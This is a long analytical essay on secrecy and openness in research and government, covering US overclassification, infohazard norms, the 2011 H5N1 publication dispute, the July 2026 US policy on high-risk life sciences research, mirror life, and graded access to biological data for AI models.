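Kantrowitz also thought the damage grows over time. Access to secrets brings status, so insiders learn to use secrecy against their rivals, and others copy them when they see that it works and goes unpunished. President Reagan's 1982 order on classification forbade officials to use secrecy to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz read this list as a short guide to how secrecy corrupts. But such habits take time to spread, so a new organisation can keep secrets and still work well for a while. He explained the success of secret American science in the Second World War this way.

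### Secret programmes that worked

Kantrowitz gave few examples, and some secret programmes seem to contradict him. The NSA apparently knew about differential cryptanalysis long before open researchers did, and by then the agency was more than twenty years old. Lockheed's secretive Skunk Works was in its fourth decade when it developed the F-117 stealth aircraft, which the US Air Force flew for seven years before admitting it existed. Neither organisation had obviously decayed. Private companies also develop most of their products in secret, and many do well.

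Companies are the easiest of these cases for Kantrowitz to explain, because he was suspicious of projects that face neither public scrutiny nor a market. A company with a bad product finds out when customers refuse to buy it. The F-117 and differential cryptanalysis could also be tested, by checking whether the aircraft showed up on radar and whether the attack recovered a cipher's key. The results didn't depend on what the head of the project wanted to believe. Secrecy probably does the least harm where such a test exists.

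The Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, had no such test. Its success depended on telling real warheads from decoys, and the government classified the research on decoys. Kantrowitz agreed that the designs should be secret. But because the underlying science was secret too, the public could only watch rival experts interpret evidence that nobody else could see.

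The Navy's A-12 stealth bomber also fits his account. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the highly classified project was on course. Within weeks the contractors admitted that it was late and far over budget, and Cheney cancelled it in January 1991. Unclassified programmes overrun too, so this is weak evidence that secrecy was to blame.

The main disagreement is over whether the harm from secrecy grows over time. If it stays constant, a government can reasonably keep a secret for as long as the secret is valuable enough. If it grows, even useful secrecy should have a time limit. The NSA and Skunk Works are evidence that secret organizations don't decay rapidly, though nobody knows how well they would have done in the open, and their worst failures may still be secret. The evidence for a constant harm is better, such as GCHQ's failure to think of digital signatures.

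Kantrowitz's most persuasive example was also about codes. Bobby Inman of the NSA had objected that open research on cryptography would show other countries that their codes were insecure. His objection implied that a few mathematicians working in the open would find things that those countries' best secret efforts would miss. Kantrowitz asked why the NSA would not be missing things too. He proposed small, open research programmes, separate from the secret ones, to give early warning of what an adversary might discover.

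### How openness exposed a flaw in HAWK

A recent competition in cryptography worked much as Kantrowitz hoped. In 2022 NIST asked for new digital signature schemes to resist attack by quantum computers, and it let anyone study the candidates. The team behind one candidate, HAWK, included researchers at Leiden and at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

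HAWK survived two years of expert review. Then, in July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found in about 60 hours for around $100,000. The one researcher working with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an efficient way to find a certain hidden symmetry in such a lattice would allow an attack, but had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently. The model found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be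 as strong as their designers intended, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it (The Hacker News, 2026).

If NIST had kept the candidates secret, nobody outside could have found this flaw before people began to rely on the scheme. But publishing the candidates did not guarantee that reviewers would find it sooner. A cryptographer argued in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack only extended well-known tools, so human reviewers could have found it during those two years, but too few people study such problems closely.

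Anthropic did not publish immediately either. It told HAWK's designers in June and agreed with them on how to announce the result. The delay did no harm, because nobody was using HAWK. An attack on a deployed system would be much riskier to publish. Users would need replacement software before attackers could use the paper, and no replacement could protect encrypted messages that an attacker had already recorded. Anthropic acknowledged this problem and left it for governments, companies and academics to help solve. Staying silent would also be risky, because someone else with a similar model might find the same flaw. The usual practice for software flaws is to tell the makers first and the public later, and that is probably best here too.

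### How much the American government overclassifies

Two official commissions concluded that the United States classifies too much. The first, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, described secrecy in its 1997 report as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. It argued that the government would protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall.

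The second commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, found that agencies had failed to share what they knew. By March 2000 the CIA had learned that one of the future hijackers had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI did not start looking for them until late August 2001. Overclassification was only part of the problem, since officials also misunderstood the legal limits on sharing and nobody was in charge of the whole case.

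Several officials have estimated how much classified government information does not need to be secret. Rodney McDaniel, a senior official on Reagan's National Security Council, thought only about a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 2004 Carol Haave of the Defense Department told a House hearing that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, put the figure at three-quarters of what he had read.

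These estimates all point the same way, but their basis is weak. None of the three was based on a sample of documents or a stated test. Kean had mostly read reports on one subject, many of which the attacks had already made out of date.

The official statistics mainly measure activity. Price (2017) reports in *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* that agencies made 39,240 original classification decisions in fiscal year 2016 and carried over earlier ones 55.2 million times. That is about 1,400 carried-over decisions for each new one, so one unnecessary marking can be repeated many times.

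The costs are even less clear. FAS (2009) reported an official estimate of $9.85 billion for protecting classified information in 2008. More recent data are too erratic to total. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) shows agencies' reported spending on security clearance investigations falling from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rising to $983 million in 2024. The office does not know whether spending changed or agencies counted it differently. None of these figures include the cost of mistakes that secrecy allowed.

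The office's inspectors also examined 161 classified documents from five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent of them. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, which does not show that the contents should have been public. The guides that staff follow when marking documents are more worrying. The inspectors reviewed nine and found eight deficient in some way. Three failed to give specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency, none of the employees they interviewed used the guide or knew it existed.

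### Why officials withhold too much

The 9/11 Commission attributed excessive secrecy to officials' incentives. Officials risk punishment if they share too much but almost nothing if they share too little, and nobody is held responsible for the long-term harm of overclassifying.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability q that releasing a document would do harm. A harmful release would cost the official R in blame, and needless secrecy would cost W. The official's safest choice is to withhold the document whenever qR > (1 − q)W, which means whenever

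q > W/(R + W).

If R is 99 times as large as W, the official will withhold anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of doing harm. If nobody punishes needless secrecy, W is zero, and the official will withhold anything that carries any risk. Under Executive Order 13526, officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about whether to do so. But a rule like this has little effect on people who expect blame only for releasing something harmful.

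### Secrecy inside research communities

Researchers have similar incentives even where no law requires secrecy. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) described them among people who work on AI safety. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea seems clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim without hearing the idea. Beren compared an information hazard to an asset that is overpriced because nobody can bet against it.

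People who think an idea is dangerous also rarely test it or search the literature for it. Beren eventually learned some of these secrets, and they were often ideas that machine-learning researchers had published years before, with mixed results. Failed experiments seldom get published, so an idea that seems to be missing from the literature may be one that several doctoral students have already tried and abandoned. When people keep such ideas secret, others can end up repeating the same failed experiments.

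One common remedy is to share dangerous ideas only with a small group of trusted experts. Beren objected that such a group would soon be overloaded, and that most future insights will come from people who are not yet in it. Einstein was a patent clerk when he published his first great papers. If physics had circulated only among professors at a few elite universities, he could not have built on it. Similarly, if only the experts of 2012 had been allowed to read about later advances in machine learning, most later contributors would never have entered the field.

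Some fields depend more on individuals. Claude Shannon, for example, worked out most of information theory by himself, though he too built on published work. A more serious difficulty is that many people who keep ideas about AI secret want to slow machine learning down, so they might regard Beren's second example as a success. Beren answered that other AI researchers will keep sharing their work, so secrecy mostly slows the smaller field of AI safety. This is plausible, but it rests on personal observation, and readers cannot check the examples because Beren did not name the ideas.

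People who work on biosecurity in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, have complained of similar problems. Even senior members disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and they cannot easily explain their judgements without spreading the information. Newcomers therefore defer to a few insiders, many of whom are too busy to teach them. Some newcomers consider only a short list of approved projects, such as protective equipment, when other defences might be better.

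Secrecy also makes it hard to persuade anyone outside the group. One member of the movement calculated that powered respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population, at $500 each, would cost $40 billion. They would last about five years, so the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year, not counting storage. Advocates can justify this expense only by describing a threat that ordinary equipment would not stop, which they feel unable to discuss. Some outsiders have become suspicious of policies whose supporters will not give their full reasons.

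A grant-maker in the field replied that concern about spreading dangerous information explains only part of this silence. Writing things up also takes time, and organisations worry about their donors and public image. If that is right, organisations could be much more open without revealing anything dangerous.

### Power and misconduct

People who control secrets can also use them against colleagues. Beren warned that leaders can defend almost any decision by saying the real reasons are too dangerous to share. They can stop staff from telling each other about bad behaviour, and threaten a whistleblower with dismissal for breaking the rules on dangerous information. An honest leader with a real secret would say the same things, so staff cannot tell whether a leader is misusing secrecy.

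Governments have used secrecy to hide misconduct. During and just after the Second World War, doctors working with the American atomic programme injected hospital patients with plutonium. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official, Colonel O. G. Haywood, ordered that documents on human experiments stay secret if they might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

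Courts sometimes accept a claim of secrecy without checking it. In 1948 an American bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Supreme Court accepted the refusal in 1953 without reading the report, so the judges could not decide for themselves whether it needed to stay secret. A victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It described poor maintenance and revealed little or nothing about the secret equipment. A later court declined to treat the Air Force's claim as fraud, reasoning that details about the aircraft could have seemed sensitive at the time.

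### Remedies

One way to limit overclassification is to define narrowly what may be secret. Beren would accept secrecy for an AI idea only with strong evidence that the idea advances AI more than a typical good conference paper, works on real systems at scale, is not already known to the field and is not useful for safety. These conditions would prevent most exaggerated claims of danger. But proving that an idea works would require someone to build it before calling it dangerous, which would be a bad rule for pathogens.

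The AI company Conjecture tries to make secrets harder to create. Its *Information Hazard Policy* treats an item as secret only if there is a written list of everyone who knows it, including a coordinator. Nobody seems to have measured whether rules like this reduce needless secrecy.

Expiry dates put the burden on whoever wants a secret to last. In fiscal year 2011, American agencies put a limit of ten years or less on 70 per cent of their original classification decisions, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). But many older records still need a review before release, and that takes a great deal of work. The National Coalition for History reported that agencies reviewed 87.2 million pages in fiscal year 2015.

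Deadlines therefore work only if there are enough people or machines to meet them. In 2024 agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working on declassification. The State Department has begun using AI to help review old diplomatic cables, and had processed 450,000 this way by June 2024. This could make deadlines much easier to meet, but a systematic error would release many real secrets at once.

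Appeals let someone outside the original agency review its decision to keep a document secret. In 2024, the highest panel for such appeals considered 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, or 79 per cent altogether, and kept 7 entirely secret. A second opinion therefore often changes the decision. These figures don't measure how often agencies are wrong, because people appeal over the documents they most want to see, and old secrets become less sensitive. Some of the released papers, for example, concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961.

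The panel is far too slow to clear its backlog. It decided 14 appeals that year, closed another 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones, so the backlog fell by 24. About 1,200 were still waiting, and clearing them at that rate would take 50 years. People with security clearances can also challenge a classification from inside the government, but only one such challenge reached the panel in 2024.

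Reviewers are most useful when they are independent and have the power to act. The appeals panel can overrule an agency, though most of its members come from departments that classify information. The Public Interest Declassification Board is more independent, with members chosen by the president and the leaders of both parties in Congress, but it can only give advice. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board again called for the release of 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence that the 9/11 Commission had wanted the public to see. These were still classified more than twenty years after the attacks.

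## How risky biological research is reviewed and published

Most research on dangerous pathogens is unclassified, and the scientists who do it expect to publish. Under NSDD-189, American officials who fund such work can classify it or leave it open, but they have little power to keep only the most dangerous part out of print. In 2011, two papers on bird flu led them to look for an option between classifying research and leaving it open.

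### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. It had not caused a pandemic because it does not spread easily from person to person. The dispute began that year, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, when two teams announced that they had separately made versions in the laboratory that could pass between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both received money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve naturally to start a pandemic, and which changes in the virus should worry people who monitor it.

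Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could only give advice, to read both before publication. In 2005 the board had supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, but in December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions of these papers and leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to people who needed them to protect public health.

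The editor of *Science* was willing to consider withholding the details if the government produced a clear written plan for sharing them with responsible scientists. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work so that governments and the public could discuss it, but the pause lasted a year.

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

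The plan for sharing the information never appeared, partly because too many people had a good reason to see it. Laboratories in every country where H5N1 was circulating might want to check their samples for the same changes, and vaccine developers might want the details too. Fouchier thought the list would include about 1,000 people in more than 100 organisations, and that information shared with so many people would not stay confidential.

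Grimes's leak model gives a less pessimistic estimate. At his lowest leak rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 0.4 per cent chance of coming out in a year. At the rate he estimated for the FBI's forensic scandal, the chance is about 22 per cent. The higher figure probably fits this case better, because the recipients would have been scientists in dozens of countries, with no security clearances and no common employer to punish them. Fouchier had also described the work at a conference in Malta that September, and reviewers had read the manuscripts.

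American law made selective sharing even harder. Export rules exempt published research, but sharing details withheld from publication could have required a licence for each foreign recipient. The government also could not easily restrict an unclassified document to selected readers, because anyone may request such documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

Restricting access to the research also raised a question of fairness. Countries with outbreaks send virus samples to foreign laboratories, and in 2011 they negotiated an agreement through the World Health Organization (WHO) that promised them a share of the benefits. Indonesia had stopped sending samples a few years earlier because it thought the existing arrangement favoured rich countries. If Western governments had then decided who could read research on those viruses, other countries might also have stopped sending samples,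 and everyone would have known less about the outbreaks.

In February 2012 the WHO brought together 22 people, most of them flu researchers and public health officials. They concluded that publishing the papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing edited versions soon, largely because nobody could set up a workable system for sharing the omitted details.

### The board changes its mind

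The advisory board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

The board gave several reasons for the change. The revised papers explained the results better and showed that the modified viruses were less deadly than early reports had suggested. The members had also heard new evidence that the findings could help with surveillance, and they no longer thought the papers would immediately help someone do harm. But the failure to find a way of sharing the details must have mattered too. In December the members had chosen to redact the papers and share the details selectively, but by March they had to choose between full publication and none.

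One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH afterwards that the organisers had chosen speakers and an agenda likely to produce this result. His letter soon leaked. His complaint about the speakers was fair, since several had an interest in seeing the work published. But a different agenda might not have saved the December plan, because its practical problems would have remained.

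*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after a delay of about six months and with nothing withheld. The dispute had publicized which results a panel of security experts considered most dangerous, which is a severe attention hazard. But the delay made the papers clearer and led flu researchers to stop making such viruses for a year. The papers have helped defenders, and no attacker is known to have used them. Soon after publication, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included the findings in a list of changes for surveillance laboratories to look for.

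### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier, unlike Kawaoka, also had to deal with export controls. European Union law requires a licence to export certain dual-use technology, including information about some pathogens, and the Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript to a journal in Washington counted as an export. Fouchier at first said he would send it without permission. He then applied under protest, and the government gave him a licence in late April 2012.

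Fouchier's employer took the government to court, arguing that the law exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It read the exemptions narrowly because the law is meant to stop the spread of weapons, and it held that his research had a practical aim and went beyond what others had published. An appeal court in Amsterdam set this ruling aside on procedural grounds in July 2015, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish.

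If the Haarlem court was right, a European government can stop a paper from leaving the country, whoever paid for the research. But the government would have to read and understand the manuscript quickly, and scientists would have to know to ask for permission. Many biologists did not know that submitting a paper could count as exporting weapon-related technology.

### American rules from 2012 to 2025

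The bird flu papers reached the advisory board after the experiments were over and the manuscripts were ready. Since then, American officials have tried to find risky projects earlier.

| Year | Policy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal policy on dual-use research of concern | Agencies look for risky projects among those they fund, using 15 listed agents and seven kinds of experiment |
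| 2014 | Institutional policy | Universities and other institutions must look for them too |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Officials review some projects before deciding whether to fund them |
| 2024 | Combined policy | Merges the earlier rules and covers more research |
| 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspends funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and orders a new policy |

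The government issued the first of these on the day the board began its March meeting. The 2014 policy gave universities a larger role on the grounds that they know best what goes on in their own laboratories (Federal Register, 2014). But universities also have a reason to approve the research, since they receive part of the grant money. From October 2014 to December 2017, the government stopped funding certain gain-of-function studies on influenza and two coronaviruses. Such studies give a pathogen a new or stronger property. Few projects ever went through the review that replaced the pause in 2017.

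The COVID-19 pandemic made risky biological research a political subject, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, whose research the United States had partly funded. The White House's 2024 policy sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy divided these studies into dual-use research and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

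This policy was to start on 6 May 2025. Shortly before then, COGR, which represents research universities, and two professional societies complained that NIH had still not explained what paperwork it wanted. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

In the meantime, NIH suspended American projects that seemed to meet the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It also ended support for such work in foreign countries that it considered hostile or poorly supervised, according to the June 2025 notice quoted by the University of Maine.

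### The July 2026 policy

The White House published the replacement on 28 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. To fall under the ban, a project must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
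- weakening immunity to it or the vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that no longer exists

The project must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example by causing a large loss of crops or an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The rules now cover any biological agent, while the older ones applied mainly to listed agents.

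Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes, with similarly serious consequences, can still receive funding after a review. Before applying for a grant, the lead scientist must decide whether the project belongs in either group and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the university or company certifies every application.

If the answer may be yes, the scientist works with the institution's review committee to compare the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. If the funding agency is interested, the scientist and the committee then write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiments out of the forbidden group.

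The agency passes these documents to a single review body for the whole government, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. In an emergency, or when national security is at stake, the body can make one within 30 days. The agency then makes the final decision. The policy calls the review body an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts.

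Once a project is funded, the institution's committee reviews it at least once a year. Scientists who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. This rule matters because experiments can have unexpected results. In the 2001 mousepox study, for example, researchers unintentionally made a virus that could kill vaccinated mice.

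The central review body may also audit up to 25 per cent of scientists' attestations that their work is not covered. If it audited a random 25 per cent, a false attestation would have a 75 per cent chance of escaping the audit. But there is no minimum, so the body could audit none. NIH alone makes roughly ten thousand new research grants in a typical year, and checking a quarter would mean about 2,500 audits, which is a lot for one panel that also has to review the riskiest proposals.

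Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that their compliance affects the government's decision to pay them. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), this exposes them to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from people who knowingly obtain its money by false statements.

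The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries the government lists as a concern, or with listed foreign institutions and people abroad. Before funding other foreign research that could pose a threat, officials must judge whether the supervision is adequate.

### What the policy leaves alone

This policy mainly controls funding. It does not criminalize any experiment, and a company that takes no federal money can ignore it, though doing so may count against later applications. Universities with federal life sciences funding must report similar work paid for by others, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. The government admits in a footnote that a complete ban would need new legislation.

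The policy leaves journals even more freedom. It suggests that they set up procedures for papers on potentially dangerous research, and that editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. If Fouchier had done the same work in 2026 with only Dutch money, the policy would not have allowed American officials to stop *Science* from publishing it.

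The policy addresses information risks before anyone writes a paper. Its definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, so reviewers may count a project as dangerous because of what readers would learn, even if the pathogen would never leave the laboratory. They can also make limits on sharing information a condition of the grant. Lewis and colleagues recommended this kind of early review, but the grant conditions are harder to reconcile with NSDD-189, which generally forbids such limits on unclassified research. The health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing, but someone will have to decide what happens when a grant condition prevents publication.

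Purely computational research can also continue, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list. A team can therefore design a new biological agent on a computer, and the ban applies only when a proposal includes making the agent. A White House group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a month earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined scientists in asking Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Screening would give the government a second chance to stop a dangerous design, since anyone who wants to make it usually has to buy the DNA. Some scientists also want to restrict the data that such designs depend on through graded access.

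### Missed or uncertain deadlines

The policy is dated 20 July 2026. Counting from that date, agencies had until 18 October to set up the central review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) repeats both time limits, but another passage of the policy gives departments 180 days to issue their guidance, or until mid-January 2027.

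Neither the body nor the guidance seems to have been public by early December. On 28 November the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*, a web page for its scientists, explained the July policy without mentioning any agency's instructions. This is only weak evidence, because universities can be slow to update their websites. In a separate reform, NIH published a draft policy on laboratory biosafety in August, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October.

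Any delay affects research the government may eventually allow. NIH's notice keeps every project flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. Some of these projects stopped in mid-2025, so by December 2026 their staff had waited nearly a year and a half.

### Support and criticism

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He thinks some research is too risky to do, whatever precautions the laboratory takes. If an accident could start a pandemic, most of the people at risk never agreed to the experiment.

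The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, also welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he noted that most of the seven outcomes had appeared in a 2004 National Academies report, and that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He liked the review of borderline cases too, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might try.

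Most other complaints were about the wording. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous. This is a fair criticism. The policy bans projects with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but does not define that phrase. Projects need only a review if experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". A scientist who puts the chance at 10 per cent cannot tell which rule applies. The policy also says that the plan for reducing risk is not a way to allow potentially dangerous research, although the purpose of the review is to allow some of it.

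Several experts had already called the executive order vague in May 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, cautiously supported the order. But after reading the policy, he thought agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as Reardon (2026) reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, suspected that its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general.

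Lipsitch and Gronvall had both viewed the 2024 policy more favorably. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus for being clearer than its predecessors, while Gronvall thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. One of them supports strict rules and the other worries about excessive ones, yet both prefer the older text, so the problem with the new policy is probably its drafting as well as its strictness. The new policy does address Lipsitch's 2024 complaint about the lack of public information on reviews, by requiring the central body to publish an annual report on its recommendations.

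The larger disagreement is about preparing for pandemics. ASM argued that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training. A hospital infection specialist quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) made the same case. Another asked what gap the new review body would fill and who would choose its members.

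Officials reply that the policy does not ban the development of vaccines and treatments. But scientists developing a vaccine may want to test whether a virus could evolve to escape it, and the experiment could produce one of the seven outcomes. Under the policy, reviewers should weigh the benefits of such work against the harm, but the policy does not specify how large a benefit would be enough or whether any benefit could exempt a project from the ban.

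Penalties make the vagueness more harmful. Scientists can lose their funding for failing to recognise that their work has become dangerous, even if they made an honest mistake, but nobody will punish them for avoiding a useful experiment. Officials who classify documents face the same incentive, and they withhold too much. Some biologists will probably leave the field or choose safer subjects, and counts of rejected grants won't include them. Whether more people die as a result depends on how much the lost experiments would have contributed to vaccines and disease surveillance, and neither side has a good estimate of that.

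### The warning about mirror life

The policy bans funding for mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would have all of these molecules in the opposite form.

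Biologists had for years discussed making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They were partly curious, and partly hoped that mirror molecules might be useful as drugs that the body breaks down slowly. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to detect reversed ones. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria could then spread with little to stop them and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

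One objection is that mirror bacteria would starve, because most of their food would have the wrong shape. The scientists replied that some nutrients are the same in both forms, so a mirror bacterium might survive on those. Nobody can test this directly without making the organism. The case for stopping therefore depends on how large the disaster could be and how little people would lose by giving up mirror bacteria. They could still study mirror molecules, which the warning did not oppose.

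Publishing all this created an information hazard, since it described a possible weapon to anyone who might want one. But the group had reasons to think silence would be more dangerous. The people closest to making a mirror cell were ordinary scientists who saw it as an exciting goal, and some of the group, including Adamala, had been working towards it themselves. The group could hardly expect colleagues in other countries to abandon the goal without being told why, and a single laboratory that had not heard about the danger could have continued the work in good faith.

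The warning also gave malicious readers little immediate help. The group estimated that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and that making them would take a large effort by skilled people. The idea was already public, and explaining why mirror bacteria would be dangerous did not supply the methods still needed to make them. In Bostrom's thought experiment, where nuclear weapons are easy to make, the same openness would be disastrous because explaining the danger would reveal how to make the weapon.

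Timing also mattered, because it is much easier to give up a goal than a finished discovery. Szilard's embargo and the bird flu review both came when scientists already had results or were racing to get them. With mirror life, nobody had a result to withhold, and few scientists had careers or companies that depended on getting one.

Openness still carries a long-term risk, because the warning will still be public when the methods become cheap. Publishing it would have been a mistake if the world had done nothing with the extra time. There has been some progress. A footnote to the July 2026 policy lists the creation of mirror organisms as a way of making a biological agent more harmful. That removes American federal money from such projects, but private and foreign funders can still pay for them. Scientists have not yet agreed on which earlier steps toward a mirror cell to give up, because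 some of the tools for making useful mirror molecules would also help someone build one.

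## How access to biological data and models is graded

Journals and review panels judge one paper or one experiment at a time, but an AI model can learn from thousands of results and find patterns that appear in none of the original papers. The July 2026 policy does not cover most purely computational work, so some scientists want to control the data that such models learn from.

### Why control is moving from papers to data

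Biological AI models work much like the language models behind chatbots, but they learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. One such model, Evo 2, learned by predicting each next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. It can often identify harmful mutations without having been trained on labelled examples, because natural selection tends to remove these mutations and so makes them rare in the data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that regulators now have to consider what AI can infer from datasets too large for ordinary reviewers to inspect.

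One measurement of how a mutation changes a virus may be harmless to publish, but a table of many thousands of them could let a model predict the effects of mutations nobody has tested. The American rule on classifying collections of harmless facts is little help here, because most pathogen data come from open research.

Many of the models are open too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The survey team assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail and found that 61.5 per cent of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open source. That percentage comes from a small group of tools, but the survey also found no link between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely its developers shared it.

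The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, recommends in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that developers set stricter access for riskier tools, balanced against the need for scientists everywhere to have a fair chance of using them. Developers cannot recall a model once they have published it, but governments can still set rules for data that nobody has collected yet.

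### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. At a conference for the fiftieth anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent people from using AI for purposes such as developing biological weapons. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed a scale of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how each level would work.

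| Level | What AI could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
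| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or medicines | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
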